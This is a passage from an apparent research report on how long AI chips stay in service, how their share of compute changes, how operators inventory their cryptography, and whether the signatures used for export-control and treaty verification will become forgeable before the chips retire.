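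The investor Michael Burry accuses large technology companies of inflating their profits by understating depreciation, which he estimates they will do by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Darden's *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*, a business-school case study, quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry expects GPUs to be obsolete in two or three years because better ones appear so quickly. Amazon partly agreed in 2025, when it cut the accounting life of some AI hardware from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. The price of renting an H100 also fell, from more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 to $1.70 an hour on one-year contracts by October 2025, according to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*.

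NVIDIA and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, defend depreciation schedules of four to six years. CoreWeave points to its five-year customer contracts and the high resale value of older chips (Duprey, *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*, 2026). Rents have also recovered somewhat, with one-year H100 contracts back at $2.35 by March 2026. Blockworks cites an estimate that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. That comparison leaves out electricity and other running costs. In July 2026, Shaping Tomorrow was still watching for a second large cloud company to follow Amazon (*AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess*, 2026).

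Zeoli, who writes an investment newsletter, thinks six years is a reasonable life for an accelerator but objects to depreciating it by the same amount every year. In his example, an H100 bought in 2023 earns about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. Equal annual depreciation therefore makes a young fleet look more profitable than it will be later.

An accounting life is a company's forecast, and it doesn't establish when the company will switch a chip off, because the company can keep using the chip after its book value reaches zero. Amazon shortened its schedule to five years, yet the head of its cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a model NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Goedecke cites the remark as evidence that GPUs last. Even if Burry is right that a GPU loses most of its value in three years, its owner could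 still have good reason to run it for eight, because the owner has already paid for the chip and only needs it to earn more than it costs to run.

### Failures in large clusters

The most quoted failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times and faulty GPU memory interrupted it 72 times. That is about nine interruptions a year for every hundred GPUs, which some commentators have reported as a 9% annual failure rate. Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions, not dead GPUs, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

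Replacement records from the Delta supercomputer in Illinois are more useful. Its operators replaced six cards among 448 A100s observed for 895 days and 608 H100s observed for 146 days. Zeoli calculates annual replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. At the A100 rate, about 3% of the cards would need replacing over eight years. But six replacements are too few to give a precise rate, and the H100 records cover less than five months, which is too short to show whether failures rise as cards age.

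Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a longer record. It ran 27,756 V100 GPUs for five and a half years at more than 80% utilisation, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error, which the hardware can detect but not correct. This figure leaves out other kinds of failure, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. Zeoli traces that claim to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Goedecke suspects the architect was guessing, since someone who knew the actual failure rate would probably have given it.

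Estimates of how long the chips physically last are much rougher. One expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expects AI chips to break down after five to ten years, but to be worth running for only three to five years.

### When owners retire working chips

Cloud companies have kept several GPU models in service for longer than that, and the chips still worked when the companies decided to retire them. By Zeoli's count, Google and Microsoft stopped renting out the K80 about seven years after its launch. Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years, in September 2025, and Google planned to shut down its last P100s after nine, on 21 September 2026.

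These ages are counted from each model's launch, so they show how long a model can remain in a cloud company's service but overstate the age of many individual chips at retirement. A company that bought V100s three years after launch would have used them for only about five years.

Old chips stay in use partly because owners give them easier work. The computer scientist David Bader estimates in *The big wrinkle* that a GPU is suitable for training AI models for 18 to 24 months and can then answer users' queries for about five more years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, studied the five AI chip designs, starting with the V100, that were no longer used to train frontier models. The median time from a chip's release to the last very large model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5.

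The A100 shows why owners keep using their chips after that. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and by September 2026 the market price was $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so it still earns roughly three times that. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after the model's launch.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited electricity has to consider how much it earns per kilowatt. If a new GPU would earn several times as much from the same power, the owner may replace an old one that is still profitable. Shortages keep old chips in service longer, because customers who can't get new chips will pay for old ones.

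Software support may end before either of these. NVIDIA ended support for the V100's generation in its CUDA programming software in August 2025, eight years after launch. Owners can keep using an older version of CUDA, but a manufacturer that has stopped supporting a chip is unlikely to write post-quantum firmware for it.

The best-known example of long use is in Google's own data centres. Fortune (2025) cites analysts who say the company still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Zeoli attributes the same claim to Alphabet's infrastructure chief, so the reports are probably not independent. The claim would be true even if only a few TPUs of that age were left.

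Total life is the hardest of the four to measure, because a chip often disappears from public records once its first owner sells it. Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that swing with shortages and gluts. A resold chip might work for several more years or go straight to a buyer who wants it for parts. This report uses six years below as a medium service life and nine years as a long one, but some chips will last longer than nine.

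### How much computing power old chips hold

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100. An A100 counts as about 0.3 and a B300, from the Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. A fleet can therefore contain many old chips that provide little of its computing power.

Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up about 15% of the units sold from 2022 to 2025 but only about 9% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates. Both shares are slightly low because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei starts in 2024. The share of units is the better guide to the work of enrolling new identity keys, since each chip needs its own, while computing power is the better guide to what someone could do with the chips.

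The share of computing power in old chips depends mainly on how fast the total is growing. Suppose the installed total doubles every T months and nobody retires anything. The chips that are now more than *a* months old are the entire total from *a* months ago, so their share is

2^(−a/T).

Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019, which means it doubled about every ten months. At that rate, chips more than four years old provide 2^(−48/10), or about 3.6%, of the total.

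In a newer estimate, from October 2026, that covers all the large chip designers, Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. This measures new sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed total eventually grows at the same rate. Chips over four years old then make up 2^(−48/9), or about 2.5%, of installed computing power.

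If owners retire every chip at age R, the oldest chips drop out of both the old group and the total:

share = (2^(−a/T) − 2^(−R/T)) / (1 − 2^(−R/T)).

The last row of the table shows what would happen if growth slowed to one doubling every two years.

| Doubling time | Nothing retired | All retired at 6 years | All retired at 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 3.6% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 9 months | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
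| 24 months | 25% | 14% | 22% |

While growth is this fast, the retirement age hardly matters, because newer chips make up far more of the total than six-year-old ones. A slowdown would matter far more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing rapidly after 2026. If spending levels off, the chips on sale now will make up a large part of the total for much longer.

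Chips sold by the end of 2022 will probably make up closer to 1% than 2.5% of total capacity at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for 2022 add up to about 283,000 H100-equivalents, and the total sold by the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity recently grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. Chips from 2022 would then make up about 0.5% of it, and chips from earlier years might double that share. The share is this low because sales rose about sixfold in 2023, much faster than the growth rate in the formula.

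Accounting for retirements would change these totals only slightly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips, and explains that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

### Why a small share can still matter

At the end of 2029, the chips over four years old will be those sold by the end of 2025. If growth continues and nobody retires them, they will hold only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power. That would still be 20 million H100-equivalents, which was the whole world's supply in 2025 and about 12 times what OpenAI was using at the end of that year.

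Even 1% of the 20 million H100s could repeat what was once the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that this run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 200,000 H100s would finish the same calculation in about ten weeks. Someone would still have to gather the chips in one place, connect them with a fast network and supply the power, which is much harder than buying them separately.

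Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and the amount keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Some of that decline comes from better chips, but improvements in the models also help people who have only old chips.

Resale could also move old chips to places with less oversight. In late 2025, five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so an inspector could have reached most of it through them. Each may sell its old chips to many smaller buyers. Fortune's analysts expect the black market to go on supplying China, where demand far exceeds the supply of advanced chips. Buyers who can't get the newest chips also have more reason to keep old ones running. Nobody seems to have published figures on where used accelerators end up, so this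 is more a plausible concern than a documented trend.

### Counting from the last sale

A chip is classically rooted if its boot ROM or identity key relies only on elliptic curves or RSA. The last of these chips will leave service one full lifetime after manufacturers stop selling them. Counting from the purchase of today's chips gives too early a date, because manufacturers are still selling models with no documented post-quantum boot check.

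Old models also stay on sale after their successors arrive. In Epoch AI's data, A100 sales continue for five quarters after the first H100 sales in the third quarter of 2022. NVIDIA was still selling H100s and H200s in late 2025, a year after it began selling the B200.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, estimate how long a hardware change takes to spread. They were writing about security hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips, but a new boot ROM would face similar delays. They allow one to four years for manufacturers to add the change to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older generation stops being useful for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Many of the older chips would still be running after that.

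The final row of the next table assumes that the last manufacturer to switch sells its first post-quantum accelerator at the start of 2029, and that its previous model stays on sale for another five quarters, as the A100 did.

| Model | Last sale | Out of service after 6 years | Out of service after 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 2024 | 2030 | 2033 |
| H100 and H200 | Late 2025 at the earliest | Late 2031 at the earliest | Late 2034 at the earliest |
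| Last classically rooted model (assumed) | Spring 2030 | Spring 2036 | Spring 2039 |

Chips can also sit unused between sale and first use. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by the end of that year it took only weeks. Larger projects may take longer. National Law Review reports that the biggest cloud companies have more than $100 billion of assets still under construction, and that they don't start depreciating these assets until they put them into service.

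If all manufacturers switched to new keys on the same day and computing power kept growing at its present rate, chips with the old keys would provide only about 2.5% of that power four years later. The last of them could still be running five years after that. Each additional year that any manufacturer sells a model with the old keys delays the retirement of the last chips by a year, however quickly cloud companies replace their current GPUs.

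## Recording which cryptography a server fleet depends on

An owner who plans to replace chips or give them new identity keys first has to know which keys and algorithms each chip contains. The US government wants its agencies to keep this information in a cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM), a machine-readable list of the algorithms, keys and certificates that a product depends on. Scanning tools can find much of what belongs in the list, but they can't read a boot ROM, so the operator has to rely on what the manufacturer says about the most permanent cryptography in a server.

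### What the format records

The main format for a CBOM is CycloneDX, which the software-security foundation OWASP develops and the standards body Ecma International publishes as ECMA-424. CycloneDX began as a format for software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the packages in a program and their versions. An operator can use an SBOM to find every machine with a faulty version of a library, and a CBOM to find the machines that rely on P-256, whichever library supplies it.

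OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to CBOM* divides cryptographic assets into algorithms, certificates, protocols and related material such as keys. The table shows how an operator might describe an H100's attestation in these terms.

| Asset | Typical fields | Entry for an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Type of function, exact variant, curve | Digital signature, ECDSA, P-384 |
| Key | Type of key, state, algorithm | Private identity key, active, ECDSA on P-384 |
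| Certificate | Subject, issuer, expiry date | This GPU, NVIDIA's provisioner, date from the certificate |
| Protocol | Type, version, algorithms it uses | SPDM, version the GPU reports, P-384 and SHA-384 |

The format also separates what a component "provides" from what it "uses". A library may provide P-256 even if no program on the server uses it. An inventory that ignored this difference would greatly overstate the server's dependence on P-256.

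Each key can have one of six states in NIST's key-management guidance, from "pre-activation" to "destroyed". If a key's state is "compromised", the operator should revoke and replace it. A fused key can be compromised too, but the operator can't replace it, so the inventory also needs to record whether each key can change.

*feat(cryptography): add cryptographic agility plane to CBOM* (bhess, June 2026) proposes adding a field for how a component can be changed, with values from "not-possible" and "hardware-replacement" through "firmware-update" to "runtime-config". A reviewer pointed out that two components might both need a software update, but the operator could write one and would have to wait for a manufacturer to write the other. The reviewer also warned that "software-update" doesn't prove that a post-quantum version exists. Both objections apply to GPUs, since NVIDIA may be able to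 update a signature check that no customer can change.

### What each discovery method finds

In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, White House budget director Vought (2026) tells US agencies to build their cryptographic inventories with automated tools where possible. He names network scanners, tools that search code for cryptographic functions, and tools that analyse software bills of materials (SBOMs). An operator of AI servers can also check certificate stores and run attestation queries.

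A network scanner connects to each machine and records the protocols, algorithms and certificates the machine offers. On an AI server, it would find the management controller's web interface and any encrypted service open to the network. It would miss the cryptography in the boot ROM, because it detects only what a device sends over a connection, and the boot ROM finishes running before the server opens any.

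Code scanners find calls to cryptographic functions, including ones that never reach the network. For example, a scan of NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver could find the RSA-3072 key for the H100's GSP firmware. But most firmware is closed-source, and the firmware package doesn't include the boot ROM's code.

Certificate stores show which authorities a machine trusts and when their certificates expire. They would include the operator's copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, for example, but no record that a boot ROM checks a public key against a fused hash.

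Attestation queries reveal the most about the hardware. The operator requests each chip's certificate chain and identifies the curve of every key in it. The chain shows how the chip signs its reports, but the chip may check firmware differently, as the H100 does. A report may also include a hash of the chip's settings, which the operator can compare with a reference value but can't use to recover the settings.

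Inspecting a firmware file is the closest an operator can get to seeing which signatures the ROM checks. Intel's sample output for the Agilex 7, for instance, shows P-384 keys in the firmware's signature chains. The file shows which signatures the manufacturer supplies, but the ROM might also accept another kind, and a fuse might turn one check off. An operator can't test for either possibility, because only the manufacturer can sign an image that the ROM should accept.

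Some manufacturers offer tools that report certain fuse settings, but these tools usually read the settings through the manufacturer's own firmware. OpenTitan publishes its ROM code, but the buyer of a finished chip still relies on the manufacturer's statement that the silicon contains that code.

### What the US government asks operators to record

The first of the six steps in the NSA's December 2026 advisory is an inventory. According to the passage that Valsorda quotes, operators of national security systems have to record the algorithms that each system uses for key establishment (agreeing on encryption keys), signatures and certificates. In the accompanying press release, the NSA (2026) adds "firmware validation mechanisms", which covers secure boot. It also asks operators to track systems that a quantum computer could attack, and to plan for new hardware where necessary. The last step,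 according to gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), is to single out systems that nobody can upgrade and watch them for weak cryptography.

R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) argues that these steps will take months to years, which is hard to reconcile with the NSA's call for an "immediate" transition. The think tank recommends reading "immediate" as an instruction to start now. An operator can at least send questions to manufacturers on the first day.

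Regenscheid's (2026) slides for NIST show that the draft timetable for phasing out ECDSA between 2030 and 2035 also covers RSA. Symmetric algorithms with at least 128 bits of security stay approved. A random device secret used only with such algorithms therefore doesn't need a retirement date, but an elliptic-curve key derived from it does.

Garrett notes that NIST's table rates both P-256 and RSA-3072 at 128 bits. If the reports about P-256 are right, the P-256 rating is out of date, and an inventory that recorded only "128 bits" would not distinguish the weakened keys from sound ones. An operator who recorded the curve could find the affected keys with one search.

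Other rules set earlier dates for government systems. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, gives civilian agencies until the end of 2030 to change key establishment in their most important systems and until the end of 2031 to change signatures. The 2031 date is the relevant one for secure boot and attestation. For national security systems, the NSA (2026) said in October that equipment unable to support quantum-resistant algorithms should be removed by 2030.

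The order also requires the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to publish the minimum contents of a CBOM within 270 days (by 19 March 2027). These contents must let software assess the cryptography in hardware as well as in programs. Until then, each manufacturer can decide how much to disclose.

### An inventory for one server

Suppose an operator bought a server in late 2025 and plans to use it for six years. The server has eight H100s, two Intel processors with TDX, several ConnectX-8 network cards, a management controller and an older TPM. The operator wants to replace any P-256 key under its control in 2027 and to retire everything else with the server in 2031.

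In the table, the owner is whoever created or chose the key. A question mark means the operator would have to ask the manufacturer.

| Key | Owner | Algorithm | Purpose | Can it change, and who can change it? | Planned retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU identity keys | NVIDIA | ECDSA, P-384 | Certify the GPUs' attestation keys | No | 2031 |
| GPU attestation keys | NVIDIA | ECDSA, P-384 | Sign the GPUs' reports | ? | 2031 |
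| FSP firmware-signing key | NVIDIA | ? | Lets the GPU's boot ROM check its first firmware | Algorithm: no. Key: ? | 2031 |
| GSP firmware-signing key | NVIDIA | RSA-3072 | Lets the GPU check its management firmware | ? (probably NVIDIA, by update) | 2031 |
| Identity keys of external root-of-trust chips | NVIDIA | ? | Authenticate reports on the GPU boards' flash memory | ? | 2031 |
| Processor attestation keys | Intel | ECDSA, P-256 | Authenticate reports on protected virtual machines | ? | 2031 |
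| Boot Guard key | Server maker | ? | Lets the processor check the first block of server firmware | No | 2031 |
| Network-card identity keys | NVIDIA | ? (probably ECDSA, P-384) | Identify each card | No | 2031 |
| Network-card firmware-signing key | NVIDIA | ? | Lets the card check its firmware | ? | 2031 |
| Management controller's web key | Operator | ECDSA, P-256 | Secures remote administration | Yes, the operator | 2027 |
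| Management controller's firmware-signing key | Server maker | ? | Lets the controller check its firmware | ? | 2031 |
| TPM endorsement key | TPM maker | RSA-2048 | Gives the TPM a permanent identity | Not to a post-quantum key | 2031 |
| TPM attestation key | Operator | ECDSA, P-256 | Signs the record of start-up software | Yes, the operator, to RSA-2048 | 2027 |
| TPM firmware-signing key | TPM maker | ? | Lets the TPM check its updates | ? | 2031 |

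Ten of the table's 14 rows have at least one question mark. The gaps are worst for firmware. The operator can name the algorithm of only one of the six firmware-signing keys, which it knows from NVIDIA's open-source driver. The NSA wants operators to record these "firmware validation mechanisms".

The processors' attestation keys are the most urgent entry, because they use P-256 and the operator can't replace them on its own. If Intel has no alternative, the operator has to choose between trusting the attestation reports until 2031 and retiring the processors early. The two keys marked 2027 are easy to change, but the TPM's replacement RSA key will need its own row and a retirement date of 2031 or earlier.

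### How complete real inventories are

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much cryptography real inventories miss. Measuring this would be difficult because an auditor would need a complete list to compare each inventory with. The little indirect evidence available suggests large gaps.

US agencies have had to list their cryptographic systems since a 2022 White House memo, which OWASP CycloneDX cites as one reason for keeping a CBOM. Vought's 2026 memo still includes a phase for inventory work, in 2026 and 2027. The inventories have been of some use, since Vought writes that agencies have already identified old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate. But in MeriTalk's *Federal Post-Quantum Readiness Starts With Visibility, Experts Say* (2026), government and industry leaders were still telling agencies to identify their cryptographic assets.

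Certificates are the easiest part of a fleet's cryptography to count. The chief executive of the security company Artemis told gHale that 95% of the certificates it sees across its customers use RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum. No comparable figure seems to exist for the signatures that boot ROMs check.

SBOMs have the same weakness after years of wider use. In 2026, CISA and 17 other organisations raised the minimum number of fields in an SBOM from seven to 17. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* notes that a buyer still can't check that the list is complete. In a CBOM, a missing row could mean that a chip has no such key or that nobody looked. CycloneDX allows the value "unknown" for an asset's type, and operators should record their gaps instead of leaving the rows out.

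### Extra fields for chips

A general CBOM would record that a server uses ECDSA. Four more facts would help the operator decide which chips to enrol, which to replace and in what order.

| Field | What it helps the operator decide | Answer for the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | Whether an attack on P-256 affects the chip | P-384 for the identity key |
| Shared or per-device key | How many chips one broken key would expose | Identity key: one chip. Firmware-signing keys: probably a whole product line |
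| Spare key slots, and the algorithms the ROM can use with them | Whether the manufacturer could replace a firmware-signing key | Undocumented |
| Whether the chip can enrol a new identity | Whether to collect a new key now or budget for a new chip | Unknown, because its only fused secret may be its elliptic-curve key |

CycloneDX has standard names for curves, but the other three facts would probably have to go into custom entries unless CISA includes them in its minimum contents. An operator with 100,000 GPUs of one model could record a shared firmware-signing key once, but would need a separate entry for each GPU's identity key, with the serial number and public key. Verifiers could also use those entries as the register they need at enrolment.

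Since most of the answers will come from manufacturers, the inventory should also show who gave each answer, when, and on what evidence. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* describes fields for this in the next version, which the project expected to release in autumn 2026. A manufacturer's claim about its boot ROM could then appear beside an independent laboratory's finding, each attributed to its source. The new version would also record an owner, a target date and a status for each asset, which would cover the retirement column in the example.

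A detailed inventory would also help attackers. Ivezic (2026), in *Your CBOM Is a Target List With a Long Half-Life*, warns that a CBOM ranks an organisation's weakest cryptography and stays useful for years. For fused keys, it would stay useful until the chips leave service, because the operator can't fix the weaknesses it reveals. CycloneDX lets operators keep the CBOM in a separate file from the SBOM, with stricter access rules, so they can give customers the software list without the list of weak keys.

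## Whether attestation on today's chips has an expiry date

Operators record weak keys mainly to protect their own machines. Governments have another reason to care, because several AI governance proposals would treat chips' signed reports as evidence of where the chips are and what they compute. If someone learns to forge those reports while the chips are still in use, governments can no longer rely on them as evidence.

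### Proposals that rely on chips already sold

Location checks are the closest to becoming law. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and regulators want to know whether a chip sold to one country has moved to another. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by a think tank, recommends a check based on timing. A server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message takes T milliseconds one way, the chip is at most

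D = 200 × T kilometres

from the server. Five milliseconds each way puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. The chip also has to authenticate its answer with a secret key, to show that the answer came from the registered chip and not from a stand-in. The check fails if an adversary knows that key.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a rudimentary version has worked on the H100. They estimate that new firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. NVIDIA is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of GPUs for government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000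 GPUs.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and by November it was one of three chip-security bills the Senate might add to its annual defence bill. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors said NVIDIA had privately told him it could meet them.

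Under a usage licence, a chip works only while it holds a current permission from its manufacturer or a regulator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that modified firmware might add licensing to existing accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licensing as something designers could build into future chips. In either case, the regulator signs the licence and the chip checks it, so an attacker would forge the regulator's signature instead of the chip's.

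The most ambitious proposals would help states verify an agreement to limit AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips could sign certificates recording the code and data that produced a model. Secure boot would ensure that the chip runs firmware that makes these records, and a private key in the chip would sign them. According to Petrie and Aarne, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing training records for existing hardware. The companies' software runs in a protected environment on the CPU that manages the accelerators.

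| Proposal | What chips already sold might do | What needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Sign timed answers, after a firmware update | Stronger protection against tampering |
| Usage licences | Refuse to run without a licence, after a firmware update | Licence checks in the chip's own circuits |
| Agreements between states | Sign records of some training runs | Complete records that a state could not falsify or suppress |

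Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, belong entirely in the last column. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. The enclosure would erase the signing key if anyone tried to open it. Designers could give the second processor post-quantum keys from the start.

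Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a licensing design that checks ECDSA signatures with public keys in mask ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. Even new chips with that design would have an expiry date from the day they left the factory. Ansari also rates 20 governance mechanisms by readiness and finds that treaties depend most on the least mature ones, so verifiers may have little choice for some years but to use the features of chips like the H100.

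### The argument for an expiry date

The argument has four premises:

1. Chips that matter will still be in use when some adversary can afford to forge their signatures.
2. Nobody can replace the fixed parts of those chips.
3. Verifiers would not notice the forgeries.
4. Verifiers have no evidence apart from the signatures.

If all four are true, verifiers will eventually accept false reports about chips that still matter. This does not apply to a governance scheme if any of the four is false in its case.

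#### Affordable forgeries while the chips are in use

If manufacturers are still selling accelerators without post-quantum identity keys in 2029, a break of elliptic-curve cryptography that year will affect even the newest chips on the market. A break might affect only hardware that few regulators worry about if it comes more than four years after manufacturers stop selling such chips, because at recent rates of growth, chips that old hold only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power.

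Whether an adversary could afford the forgery depends on how many keys it has to break. Suppose a smuggler wants to divert 10,000 GPUs worth $40,000 each, or $400 million in total. If breaking one shared key for $100 million would hide them all, it would add $10,000 to the cost of each GPU, which a buyer with no legal supply might accept. If the verifier checked every answer against a register of individual keys, the smuggler would have to break 10,000 keys for $1 trillion. The $100 million is the rumoured price of breaking a P-256 key, and breaking a P-384 key would cost far more.

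States can pay more than smugglers. O'Gara and colleagues note that the largest data centres under construction cost billions of dollars, and a government that wanted to hide its use of one might spend a similar sum on forgery. The premise is therefore plausible for shared keys, but it becomes plausible for the individual keys of a large fleet only once breaking each key is cheap.

#### Parts that nobody can replace

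A manufacturer cannot change a boot ROM, but it may not have to. Location checks need new firmware anyway, and in Avellar and Grunewald's plan the manufacturer gives every chip a new secret key as part of that update. The new key could be post-quantum.

This objection is strongest when the chip's owner is honest. An owner who wants to cheat could refuse the update, or install forged firmware once the elliptic-curve cryptography is broken.

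Post-quantum signatures could also disrupt the timing used to estimate a chip's distance, because ML-DSA's signing time varies. A verifier could not distinguish a slow signature from a distant chip. On Bin Junaid's small signing device, the slowest signature took 462 milliseconds longer than the fastest, long enough for a signal to reach a point 46,200 kilometres away and return. A GPU's processor would be much faster, but even ten milliseconds of variation corresponds to 1,000 kilometres. Designers could avoid the problem by using ML-DSA only while the chip and the server set up a shared secret. The chip could then answer each timed challenge with a symmetric authentication code, which takes a nearly constant time to compute.

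Another possibility is to keep the old chip and add new hardware around it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure for existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Attestation could then continue with the new processor's key, even though the key fused into the old chip cannot be changed.

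#### Forgeries that nobody notices

Verifiers with a register of real chips would reject an invented GPU. If a smuggler impersonated a real one, two machines might claim the same identity at once. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a single organisation track where every exported chip should be, even after resale. Such an organisation would be well placed to notice duplicates.

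Whoever moves a chip also controls it, and can stop it from answering while an impostor device answers from the expected location. Verifiers would then see only one valid answer. A forged usage licence would be even harder to notice, because the chip that accepts it may not report to anyone.

Verifiers might not know that forgery had become possible, just as most people can only guess which algorithms the warning of December 2026 concerned. If two states relied on the same signatures to verify a treaty, one might learn of a break years before the other and have good reason to keep it secret.

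#### Evidence from outside the chip

Most serious proposals do not rely on signatures alone, which is the best answer to the argument that attestation on today's chips will expire. CSET recommends combining timed location checks with physical inspections, and values the checks mainly for the leads they generate. NVIDIA says it will continue to verify shipments at customers' sites. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests, which would give an owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office.

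Random requests can be effective even when they cover few chips. If an owner had registered 10,000 GPUs and smuggled away 100 of them, requests for 50 randomly chosen GPUs would have about a 40% chance of including at least one missing GPU, and requests for 300 would have about a 95% chance. This method doesn't depend on a signature, as long as the embassy can recognise the right chip.

Inspectors may find it difficult to recognise a genuine chip. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that inspectors turn a chip on and have it attest cryptographically, but the inspection then relies on the same signature it was supposed to check. Their remote video inspections have a similar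 weakness. Each camera proves its identity with a certificate and a key in its hardware, and if the camera uses P-256, an attack on that curve could undermine trust in both the video and the chip.

A fingerprint from the silicon would avoid the need for keys. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a test in which parts of a GPU race each other to update a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect which part wins each round, and the pattern of wins identifies the GPU. The server chooses a new random seed for each test so that nobody can replay an old answer. In tests on 24 H200s, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

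The method is still far from ready for governance. Tee and Happel tested only two seeds on all 24 GPUs, and do not yet know whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an adversary who could run it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide that the chip had moved 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel would record the fingerprints before sale. For chips already in service, someone would have to collect the fingerprints while the chips' identity keys can still show which chip is which.

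Outside evidence is much better at showing where chips are than what they compute. An inspector can count GPUs in a room, but without trustworthy chip reports, a verifier has to infer what they are doing from signs such as power use. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation. The fourth premise is therefore mostly false for location checks, but closer to true for usage licences and records of training runs.

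### The timing condition

Three times determine whether a particular chip has a problem, all measured from today:

- L is the time until the chip leaves service.
- B is the time until some adversary can make a usable forgery.
- E is the time until verifiers have safely enrolled a post-quantum identity for the chip.

Trouble arises when

L > B and E > B.

For its last L − B years in service, the chip's signatures then prove little against that adversary. If enrolment finishes first, the chip's identity stays trustworthy, provided forged firmware cannot use the new key.

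The table applies this to two chips, one bought at the end of 2024 and the other at the end of 2027, and takes today as the end of 2026. It uses six years as a medium service life and nine as a long one. The early break comes at the end of 2028, about when IonQ expects to have a large enough quantum computer, and the late break comes at the end of 2035.

| Chip | L | Early break (B = 2) | Late break (B = 9) |
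|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 2024, used for 6 years | 4 | 2 years at risk | Retires 5 years before the break |
| Bought 2024, used for 9 years | 7 | 5 years at risk | Retires 2 years before the break |
| Bought 2027, used for 6 years | 7 | 5 years at risk | Retires 2 years before the break |
| Bought 2027, used for 9 years | 10 | 8 years at risk | 1 year at risk |

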